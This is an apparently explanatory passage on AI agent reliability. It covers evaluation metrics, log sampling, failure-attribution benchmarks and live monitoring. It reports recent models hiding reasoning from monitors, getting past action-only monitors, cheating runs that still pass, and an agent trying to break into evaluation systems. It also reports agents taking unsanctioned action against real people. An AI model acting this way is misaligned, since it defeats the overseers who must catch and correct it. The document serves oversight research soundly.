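In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents become more dependable as they become more capable. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks. Each model attempted each task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. Each model also rated its confidence after finishing.

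Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models coped much better with broken tools than with paraphrased instructions. Their stated confidence came noticeably closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, confidence was no better than before at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, which a person would need to decide which reports to check.

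The overall score is a questionable summary of this because it averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is itself an average of three measures: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions, and use similar amounts of time and money. Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the total. An agent that always gets the right answer, but by different routes, would lose points for variation that many users wouldn't care about.

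Outcome consistency for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should get 0, but with only five runs it averages 0.2. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

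One evaluation kept safety out of its overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. On τ-bench, the newest models broke safety rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

### Reading a sample of the runs

Automatic checks only find problems that someone thought to check for, so a person also needs to read some of the logs. The sample has to include passing runs as well as the failures people naturally start with, because the deleted experiment was in a passing run, and runs where the agent cheats successfully also pass.

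Reading failed runs often reveals errors in the test itself. Earlier researchers found errors such as wrong answer keys in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Runs can also pass by accident, and Cao and colleagues found some that succeeded only because the simulated customer behaved oddly. To spot these cases, the reader needs a record of the grading. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that the log include what the grader received, its scoring rules and its decision.

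The sample should be random within each group, passing and failed. If the reader picks the longest or strangest runs, they may find more problems but can't estimate how common those problems are. Suppose 800 runs passed and 200 failed, and the reader takes 50 of each. They find a false report in 5 of the passing runs (10%) and 15 of the failed ones (30%). The estimate for all 1,000 runs is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%. The unweighted rate, 20 false reports in 100 logs, is too high at 20% because failed runs make up half the sample but only a fifth of all runs.

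At 20 minutes a log, this takes about 33 hours. The sample is large enough to measure a common problem such as false reports, but not a rare one. Someone who read 50 of the solved runs in the study by Rahman and colleagues would have had between a 54% and 88% chance of missing every irreversible destructive action.

### How many clean runs rule out rare harm

Suppose the sales agent completes 300 independent runs without a harmful incident. If its true rate of harm per run were r, the chance of seeing no incidents would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when r is 1%, so the test rules out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. At a 1% rate, an agent that does 10,000 jobs a month would cause about 100 incidents in that time.

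After n clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 clean runs, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. Rare harm matters because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes, most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and harm happens only on certain tasks, the test is closer to 30 observations than 300. Harm could then still occur on nearly 10% of tasks. Running 300 different tasks is better for measuring rare harm than repeating 30, although pass^k needs the repeats.

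It also assumes that the tester would notice every incident. If the tester uses a keyword scan that misses 77% of unsafe actions, as the one in the audit did, finding nothing in 300 runs is still consistent with a true rate as high as 4.3%. A better detector can therefore help more than several hundred extra runs.

Testers can learn more from the same number of runs by creating situations in which harm is likely. For example, they could fill the disk in all 300 runs and put irreplaceable data in the largest directory. If the agent never deletes the data, it would probably do so in fewer than 1% of jobs where the disk is full. If disks fill up in one real job out of 50, the accident would happen in fewer than 0.02% of all jobs. Establishing that limit with ordinary runs would take about 15,000 of them. But the result covers only full disks, and testers can create only the situations they think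 of.

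## Finding the first mistake in a log

Once a tester knows that a run failed, they need to find the step to blame. This can mean the first mistake, which is the earliest wrong step, or the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Papers often call either one the "root cause".

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table of films. At step 16, another agent used the table to compare the rankings, but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the domestic ranking, and included the film just below it. Step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The failure is visible at step 19, but the first mistake is at step 16, because the table from step 12 was correct. Correcting that mistake would have made the run succeed, so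 it is also the decisive error.

The first mistake and the decisive error can be different steps. If an agent in the example had miscounted four search results as two at step 5, and nothing later relied on the count, the first mistake would be step 5, but the decisive error would still be step 16.

Harmless or repaired mistakes like this are common. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Of the 331 that were not decisive, the agents later repaired 62%, another 31% lasted until the end, and 7% remained but affected nothing. A reader who stops at the first apparent mistake will therefore often blame a step that the agent later fixed.

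The decisive error is hard to define because it depends on what happens after the correction. Qi and colleagues assume that the rest of the run then goes correctly. Taken literally, this would make even a mistake the agent later repaired decisive, since any run that goes correctly from that point on will succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive error by having the agent continue from the corrected step. A tester can do this, but the agent might succeed in only six of ten attempts, so the correction has only some probability of saving the run.

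### Runs with no single turning point

Some runs have no decisive error. If the sales agent forgets the filter and also labels euros as dollars, correcting only one of the mistakes still leaves the report wrong. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed. In this example, that set contains two steps.

Other runs go wrong gradually. The agent might use up its time on a series of slow queries, each reasonable on its own. Recording the whole stretch of the log where this happened is better than picking one query from it. A model asked to name a step will usually name one even when no single step was the mistake.

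Failed runs without a marked mistake are common, but the main benchmarks mostly contain runs with an agreed answer about where the first mistake is. So the accuracy figures from these benchmarks don't apply to every failed run a reviewer might receive.

### From Who&When to TRAVERSE

The first widely used benchmark for this task was Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with the decisive error and the agent that made it. In 126 of them, software assembled the team, and the logs have at most ten steps. In the other 58, people designed the team, and the logs average 52 steps.

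Older models were bad at finding the first mistake in a log. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, given whole logs, found the right step in 14.8% of short logs and 6.9% of long ones. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra on short logs and 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 on long ones. Judging from the percentages, the study used only 28 long logs, so each one changes the score by 3.6 points.

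TRAVERSE, the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their annotated runs, is larger and closer to the work agents now do. It has 1,423 runs, 885 of which contain a mistake. A judge, meaning a model that grades the run, reads the task and the log and gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. The table shows how often each judge named the exact step, with the share within three steps in brackets:

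| Judge | Software | Computer use | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% (45.8%) | 29.9% (53.2%) | 57.9% (81.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% (48.7%) | 32.3% (53.5%) | 63.2% (79.0%) |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% (32.4%) | 22.7% (39.9%) | 52.6% (84.2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% (31.5%) | 27.7% (46.8%) | 36.8% (84.2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% (30.7%) | 32.2% (54.2%) | 50.0% (81.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% (17.3%) | 24.6% (41.9%) | 39.5% (76.3%) |

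All six have successors or stronger rivals by now, so current models may do better.

The annotators agreed with each other far more often than the judges agreed with them. The annotators' kappa of 0.73 on the location of the mistake means they gave the same answer in at least 73% of runs. Some of that agreement may come from runs where both found no mistake. For the science runs, the annotators also saw a model's suggestions, which may have moved their labels closer to the judges' answers.

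The judges also had a harder job than most reviewers because nobody told them which runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 called 68% of the flawed software runs correct, and each of those verdicts counted as a failure to find the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 216 of the 306 flawed software runs and named the right step in 82 of those 216 (38%). A reviewer who knows that a run failed should tell the judge.

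### Judging whether a run failed

Rahman and colleagues say detection is far easier than localisation. They measure detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flawed runs a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The best F1 was 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use.

These scores are less impressive than they look. A judge that flagged every run without reading it would score 67.5% on software and 85.7% on computer use, because 51% of the software runs and 75% of the computer-use runs contained a mistake. The higher share of runs with mistakes also explains most of the apparent advantage in computer use.

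The best judges also raised many false alarms. Based on the published precision and recall, GPT-5.5 flagged about 55% of the correct software runs and 80% of the correct computer-use runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the correct software runs but missed most of the flawed ones, so neither model would save a reviewer much reading.

### Longer logs

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues compared methods for finding the decisive error in logs of different lengths. Existing methods found it in 35% to 50% of short logs, but the best of them found it in about 14% of the longest. The team's own method, TrajDebug, found it in just over 20% of the longest.

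Accuracy falls on longer logs partly because they have more steps to choose from. In tests by Jin and colleagues, random guessing was right on 16.4% of the short Who&When logs and 5.8% of the long ones. Their method, ReCast, was right on 45.4% of the short logs and 33.3% of the long ones, which is about three times the chance rate on short logs and nearly six times on long ones.

If a judge could rule out a fixed share of any log and guessed the first mistake from the remaining steps, a log four times as long would cut its accuracy to a quarter. Qi and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on customer-service logs averaging 29 steps and coding logs averaging 120. Its accuracy was 52.5% on the customer-service logs and 17.4% on the coding logs, a slightly smaller drop than this estimate predicts. The number of steps could therefore account for the whole drop, though coding may also be harder to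 judge than customer service.

Longer logs also cause problems unrelated to guessing. They contain more local errors, so there are more plausible steps to blame. People find them harder too, and annotators agreed less on the coding logs (kappa 0.67) than on the customer-service logs (0.91). Judges may also not see all the evidence. When Qi and colleagues prompted judges directly, they cut long logs to fit, whereas TrajDebug received summaries of distant steps. When they gave TrajDebug the same cut logs, its accuracy on customer service fell from 52.8% to 20.0%. The simpler methods may therefore have done worse partly because the judge never received some of the text.

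TRAVERSE provides weaker evidence about the effect of length. Judges did best on the science runs, which are the shortest, but those runs also involve different work. Rahman and colleagues write that errors grow with length within each domain as well, but their paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

### Near misses

Judges score much higher when near misses count as correct. On software runs in TRAVERSE, GPT-5.5 identified the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. But a window of three steps on either side covers seven steps, a quarter of an average software log. If GPT-5.5's wrong answers had been random, about 35% of all its answers would still have fallen within the window, so chance could account for roughly half of the improvement. Science runs that contain a mistake average about 12 steps, so the window covers more than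 half of the log.

An estimate that is a few steps off can still be useful to a person, since reading seven steps of a 120-step log is much quicker than reading all of it. It is less useful to software that automatically restarts the agent from the chosen step, because restarting one step too late keeps the mistake.

### Reading, splitting and tracing the log

Deng and colleagues ran several methods on all 184 Who&When logs with the same three models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Each figure is the best that any of the three achieved:

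| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 72.8% |
| Read step by step | 27.2% | 41.8% | 60.9% |
| Bisection | 37.5% | 49.5% | 64.7% |
| Check explicit constraints (AgentRx) | 39.7% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| Trace dependencies (DeFA) | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

One method has a judge read the whole log and name a step in one answer. This method was the worst at finding the exact step but the best at coming within three steps of it. The judge missed by exactly one step so often that it may have found the right place and miscounted, or chosen the message next to the mistake. Numbering each step in the log and asking the judge to quote the one it chooses would help to rule out miscounting. Near misses are also easier in short logs, and more than two-thirds of these logs have at most ten steps.

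A step-by-step judge reads the log in order and stops at the first step it flags as wrong, before reaching any later step where the agent might repair the problem. It is also more likely to stop too early when more correct steps come before the mistake. If it wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 39 correct steps to reach a mistake at step 40.

With bisection, the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then splits that half again until one step remains. A 120-step log takes about seven decisions. If each is right 90% of the time, the final answer is right only 48% of the time.

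AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues, turns the task and the tool descriptions into explicit constraints, lists the steps that break them, and has a model choose among the violations. A rule such as "exclude deleted orders from every sales query" would flag the sales agent's mistake immediately. But the method can only find violations of rules that have been written down. Qi and colleagues measured its accuracy at 36.3% on their customer-service logs and 5.8% on their long coding logs.

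DeFA first links each step to the earlier steps whose results or instructions it used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and uses a model to decide which correction would have made the run succeed. The links help. When Deng and colleagues removed the record of how errors spread but kept the same candidate steps and evidence, accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Long logs remain difficult, and DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of logs with 33 to 130 steps.

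Rafi and colleagues also trace dependencies, but their system, FALAT, first describes how the task should be done, without looking at the agent's steps. This makes it less likely to adopt the agent's mistaken assumptions. It discards suspicious steps whose effects the agent later corrected or never used, tests the three best candidates, and compares its choice with the two steps on either side. Its best results on Who&When were 46.0% on short logs and 29.1% on long ones.

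For every suspected error, TrajDebug must also quote both the wrong statement and the evidence that contradicts it, which a human reviewer could do too. It then checks whether the agent resolved the error and whether the error left a lasting effect, such as a wrong order or a broken rule in the final result. On the long coding logs, it found the decisive error in 21 of 86 runs (24.4%), compared with 15 (17.4%) for the same model prompted directly.

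Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, which uses runs with planted errors. DeFA found the exact step of the error in 80.3% of 300 text logs, and ReCast did so in 91.4% after training on other logs from the benchmark. A planted error may stand out from the surrounding steps more than an agent's own mistake would.

### Replaying a run and looking inside a model

Replay is the most direct test of whether an error was decisive. The tester restores the state just before the suspected step, substitutes a correct action, and lets the agent continue. This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state and a reliable way to score the result. Huo and colleagues point out that the tester must also control the random parts of the run, or at least have a record of them, and that current testing tools offer little support for this.

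Replaying runs takes a lot of computation, but the results can be used to train a method that needs less. AgenTracer was trained on runs labelled by replaying them or by planting faults in them. Rafi and colleagues report its accuracy on Who&When as 37.3% for short logs and 20.7% for long ones.

Restarting a failed task with a diagnosis is a looser version of replay. Qi and colleagues took 57 failed runs by GLM-5.1 on customer-service and coding tasks and had the agent restart each task with advice. It succeeded in 28 with advice from TrajDebug, 24 with advice from a directly prompted model, and 20 with advice from general reflection on the failure. They did not test retries without advice, so it is unclear how many of these tasks the agent would have completed simply by trying again.

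Other methods use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the log. This model can be different from the one that ran the agent. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise the decisive step from these activations. Using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier identified the step in 47.6% of short Who&When logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model has information about the mistake that doesn't appear in its answers. But part of the gap could be because only the classifier was trained on labelled logs.

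Later symptoms tend to look worse than the original mistake. In one log, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then failed several times to get back. A method that scores each step separately may identify the last of those attempts as the first mistake. SOAP, a method by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, measures how unusual each step's activations are, then adds some of that score to the earlier steps the model relied on while processing it. This raised accuracy on short Who&When logs from 39.2% to 47.6%, and the full method scored 34.5% on long ones.

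### Scout and the choice among runs

Because the frontier judges did poorly, Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a log as correct or wrong. The training data had human labels but no explanations, so Gemini 3 Flash used the labels to write an analysis of each log, retrying until its verdicts matched them. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses for 1,904 logs. It then wrote four analyses of its own per log, and reinforcement learning favoured the ones that scored best.

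The difficulty was that about 91% of the steps were correct, so a model could do well by approving everything. Suppose a 20-step log has two wrong steps, and compare three possible ways to reward a set of labels:

| Scout's labels | Reward only a perfect match | Average of the two accuracies | Product of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Every step wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
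| One of the two mistakes found, one false alarm | 0 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| All labels right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two accuracies are the share of correct steps that Scout approves and the share of wrong steps that it flags. Rewarding only a perfect match gives Scout nothing for a partly right answer, and almost every early attempt on a long log contains an error. Averaging the two accuracies gives Scout half the full reward for approving every step. Multiplying them gives no reward for approving every step or flagging every step, but still rewards partial success.

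If the reward were only the product, all four analyses would score zero whenever none of them caught the mistake, and Scout would learn nothing from that log. The product therefore makes up 70% of the reward, and the other 30% is for correctly judging whether the log contains a mistake. On logs without mistakes, the 70% goes to analyses that approve every step.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located mistakes better than the frontier judges on held-out runs, including runs in science, a domain missing from its training. They also used Scout to select, from several attempts at the same task, the one it rated most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro made the selection.

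The gain on Terminal-Bench is about seven of 89 tasks, and it takes five attempts per task. Most of Scout's training logs also came from Terminal-Bench, so it may have learned from other attempts at the same tasks. The gains were smaller elsewhere, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the unfamiliar science tasks. Choosing the best of several runs only requires judging each run as a whole, so these results are stronger evidence that Scout can detect a failure than that it can locate the failure in the log.

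### One failed run and limited time

Since no automatic method is reliable on long logs, a person still has to check the answer. The methods above suggest an efficient order of work, shown here with the sales report:

1. **Describe the failure exactly.** "Total sales are 4% too high" is a better starting point than "the report is wrong". Check that the expected answer is itself right.
2. **Write down what a correct run needs before opening the log.** For this report, the agent has to find out which rows count as sales, exclude the others and add up the rest. Like FALAT's opening description, this makes it harder to absorb the agent's assumptions.
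3. **Follow the wrong value backwards.** The report took its total from step 3, which added up `q3_orders`, which step 2 created. In a long log, check the data halfway through the run. If a bad value persists once it appears, each check halves the search, and about seven are enough for 120 steps. Counting rows is also far more reliable than asking a model which half looks worse.
4. **Stop at the step that had sound inputs and produced a wrong result.** Quote the evidence the agent had, here the `is_deleted` column in step 1, and write the action it should have taken. If the agent had no such evidence, the fault may lie in the tool or the instructions.
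5. **Read the two steps on either side, then look ahead for a repair.** If the agent later rebuilt the table correctly, the missing filter did not cause the failure and the search has to continue.
6. **Ask a model for a shortlist.** Do this after forming a view, so that its answer doesn't steer the reading, and tell it that the run failed. Five candidates are more useful than one. On 85 logs from a benchmark called TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues found that ReCast's first choice was right 35.7% of the time, while its top five included the right step 78.0% of the time.
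7. **Replay the run if the environment allows it.** Run it ten times from step 2 with the filter added and ten times with the original query. If nine of the first ten succeed and only one of the second ten does, the missing filter was very probably decisive. If both sets mostly succeed, the original run was unlucky later on. If both mostly fail, there is at least one more mistake to find.

If an investigator runs out of time before one step stands out as the first mistake, it is safer to record the last point where the data were sound and the first where they were wrong than to guess at a step. Someone else can then continue from there.

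## Detecting failures while the agent runs

A live monitor reviews an agent's steps while the agent can still be stopped. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as tracking an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flagging anomalies, and then halting the agent or calling in a person. Such a monitor could block an email containing the inflated sales report, but it has to judge each step without knowing how the run will end.

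Waiting for clearer evidence can make the warning come too late to help. In the terminal runs described earlier, the typical failed run could no longer be recovered about four steps before it showed any visible trouble.

### What a monitor can read

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. That includes catching honest mistakes as well as misconduct, and the two leave different traces:

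| What the monitor reads | Mistakes it can reveal | Misconduct it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Repeated commands, a query without a filter | Deleting files, opening a forbidden system | The reason for the action, and whether it worked |
| Tool results | Errors, or a column the agent ignored | Data the agent had no permission to see | Whether a plausible value is true |
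| Written reasoning | A false assumption, such as "the dashboard must be out of date" | A stated plan to get around a rule | Anything the agent doesn't write down |
| Changes to outside systems | A table with 400 rows too many | A deleted directory, a sent email | Anything in systems nobody checks |

The last row is the hardest for an agent to misreport, but the evidence arrives only after the change.

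In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor (2026) calls written reasoning the most informative signal available today. Watching only actions provides a minimum level of oversight, and it works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, as deleting a database is and leaving out a filter isn't. Taylor adds that undesired behaviour is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it. Taylor's examples are hidden traits from training, but a model is also unaware of its honest mistakes. The sales agent's reasoning before the faulty query might contain only "copy the third-quarter orders into a new table".

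AISI's May report *Loss of Oversight* draws on 25 expert interviews. AISI's summary of it, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists a model's internal activations and the messages agents send one another as two further sources of evidence. The experts disagreed about whether watching actions would be enough to prevent harm, even with safeguards that block or roll back suspicious ones.

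A run can also look technically sound and still fail the user. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 107 sessions with a deployed agent. At least one of its checks flagged 55 of them, but the check on the agent's execution flagged only six. Monitoring execution alone would have missed 89% of the flagged sessions, though a flag doesn't prove that a session failed. Users repeated their request after 51.5% of failed turns and 12.6% of successful ones, which made repetition a useful signal. That signal is missing when nobody is watching the agent or when the user hasn't noticed the failure.

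### Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

In May, AISI identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. It concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked but depended on properties of today's models that might not last. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. The findings come from AISI's tests of frontier models before release, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

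One test measured the difficulty of maths problems that models could solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use. In simulations where monitors could see only the models' actions, recent models got past them more often than earlier models did.

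The first result matters for mistakes as well as misconduct. If the sales agent used summer growth to forecast Christmas sales without writing down why, a monitor would see only a series of sensible queries. Asking the agent to declare its plan first gives the monitor something to check, though the plan may leave out the key assumption.

An agent's stated plan to break a rule is strong evidence of a problem, but a lack of warning signs in its reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

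### False alarms in long runs

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of correct steps. A run of 200 correct steps then has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of finishing without a flag, so the monitor flags about 87% of such runs at least once.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 runs are bad and that the monitor catches 80% of those. It flags 40 bad runs and about 823 of the 950 clean ones, so only about one flagged run in twenty is bad. Since 5% of all runs are bad, picking runs at random would find bad ones at about the same rate. A run can trigger more than one alarm, so the reviewer would have to read about 2,000 false alarms to find the 40 bad runs.

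The table repeats the calculation for other run lengths, and for a monitor that makes a tenth as many false alarms:

| Steps per run | Clean runs flagged, at 1% per step | Flagged runs that are bad | Clean runs flagged, at 0.1% per step | Flagged runs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 31% | 1% | 81% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% | 5% | 46% |
| 200 | 87% | 5% | 18% | 19% |

The monitor's alarms become much less useful as runs get longer, even though its accuracy stays the same. For half of the flagged 200-step runs to be bad, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 4,650 steps.

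This calculation assumes false alarms are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because an agent may repeat the same odd but harmless action. If they always came in groups of five, the monitor would flag about 33% of clean 200-step runs instead of 87%. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate for whole runs as well as for single steps.

One remedy is to combine evidence across steps. If the monitor alerts a person only after five flags in the same run, about 5% of clean 200-step runs trigger an alert. This works for detecting an agent that keeps repeating a failed command. It would not catch the sales agent's missing filter, which is wrong at only one step, and it would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a directory.

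Another option is to check only consequential actions. If five of the 200 steps send, delete or pay for something, a 1% false-alarm rate on those steps flags about 5% of clean runs. If the monitor still catches 80% of the bad runs, nearly half of the flagged runs are bad. But the mistake may happen long before the consequential action. The sales agent left out the filter many steps before asking to send its report, and the email itself looks normal, so the monitor needs evidence about the report as well as the email.

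A second reviewer can also check each flag. If it dismisses 90% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones, about 18% of clean runs remain flagged, along with 36 of the 50 bad runs. About one flagged run in six is then bad. This is a clear improvement, but it depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes, which is less likely if they are similar models with the same information. A second review also can't catch the ten bad runs the first monitor missed.

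### A test of monitors on longer sessions

Longer sessions may also make the monitor less accurate. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested this with seven models that had to detect a privacy leak.

The setting was a service that handles several customers' data. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. In a clean session the detail belongs to the user, and in a leak it belongs to another customer. Xu drew both from the same small pool of values, so even a more capable model could not tell from a single transcript whose detail it was. With only one transcript, the monitors scored about 50%, the same as guessing, at every length from 2 to 64 turns.

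Xu then gave each monitor a second run of the same request, in which the other customer's data had changed, and told it to block the response if the stated detail differed. On one-turn sessions, the monitors averaged 90.0%. On longer sessions, with tool calls and results before and after the detail, the average declined smoothly, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Two of the seven, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were near perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 points. The other five held steady or improved by up to nine points, and the short-session scores did not predict which monitors would get worse.

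This result is good evidence that monitors need to be tested on sessions as long as those they will monitor, but much weaker evidence that monitors generally fail on long sessions. The test measured whether a model could find one value in each of two long transcripts and compare them, not whether it could judge a plan, notice an omission or trace an error. The sessions were synthetic, and most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o.

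Another of Xu's experiments suggests that models detect failures better when told specifically what to check. Some leaks were obvious from a single transcript, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but seven models averaged only 58.9%. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average to 83.8%. Likewise, "Check that every sales query excludes deleted orders" is a better instruction than "look for mistakes".

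However, specific instructions narrow what monitors catch. When monitors compared only the requested detail between two runs, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, because harmless wording varied between runs too.

### Predicting failure before it happens

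Some monitors are designed to predict from the first few steps whether a run will fail. Researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. Published AUROCs are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) showed that such scores may reflect little more than which tasks are hard. In its example, an agent attempts two software tasks ten times each, solving the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs rates every attempt at the second task as riskier. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 comparisons. The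 predictor ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on the 18 that compare attempts at the same task. With ties counting half, its AUROC is 0.90, even though it can't predict which attempts at either task will fail.

In real benchmarks, more than 99.9% of the comparisons are between different tasks or models. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore also compared only runs of the same task by the same model. These are their results for about 80,000 software runs by three Llama 3 models:

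| What the predictor uses | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only how often that model fails that task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The signal gets stronger as the run goes on, but it may be weaker for better agents. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, prediction was no better than chance from turn 2 to turn 20. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the score was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Each model's score is rough because there were only about 1,000 usable pairs of runs across all 17 models. The pattern makes sense if weak agents fail in obvious ways and stronger ones fail while doing work that looks reasonable.

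They also replayed recorded runs to find out how accurate a monitor must be before stopping unpromising runs frees enough computing time to solve more tasks. It needed a same-task score of about 0.84 to 0.93, while existing early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. This threshold only covers saving computation, so a less accurate monitor could still be worth having if it occasionally stopped an agent from deleting irreplaceable data.

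*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on models' internal activations predict failure from the first round of interaction. But when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar classifiers on software tasks, the average same-task score was only 0.51. The activations did clearly indicate which software project the agent was working on, which is a clue to the task's difficulty. The two studies used different tasks, so the second result doesn't refute the first. Even a classifier that recognises only difficulty can save money by stopping the agent early on tasks it nearly always fails.

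Failures may be predictable early in a run when their cause is already visible. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned unreliable results. A simple classifier could predict later failures from the first tool call, using features such as how many words the question shared with the returned page. Ordinary planning mistakes may not give the early warning that an irrelevant page does.

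An agent's stated confidence is also much more useful at the end of a run. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of long research tasks. The final rating had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, neither confidence nor any other signal of uncertainty exceeded 0.60, and even at 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. (These scores pool different questions, so some of the 0.85 may come from recognising hard ones.)

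The likely reason is that agents keep changing direction. In 86.8% of runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the agent explicitly changed its approach at least once. In one successful run, the agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then jumped to 85% when it found the right person. A monitor that stopped the run at 55% would have prevented a correct answer. Li and colleagues got better results by letting agents finish and restarting those with low final confidence. This works for research questions, but if an agent has already emailed a customer, restarting it doesn't undo the email.

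### Incidents and detection delay

The first warning may come from the system that the agent is trying to reach. In the impossible hacking test described earlier, the model's attempt to get into AISI's evaluation systems set off a security alert, without anyone having to read the model's log. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage. But in that case the agent's operator also owned the target, whereas the owner of an outside website may have no way to tell whose agent filled in a form.

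AISI has disclosed an incident in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine security test. A monitor that reviews only completed runs would be too late to stop such actions, even if it made no mistakes.

Before a real incident occurs, an operator can test how long a harmful action takes to discover by planting a harmless fault, such as a forbidden email to an internal test address. It is useful to measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm, how long a person takes to read it, and how long it takes to stop the agent and warn anyone affected. A fast monitor is little help if its alerts go unread for days.

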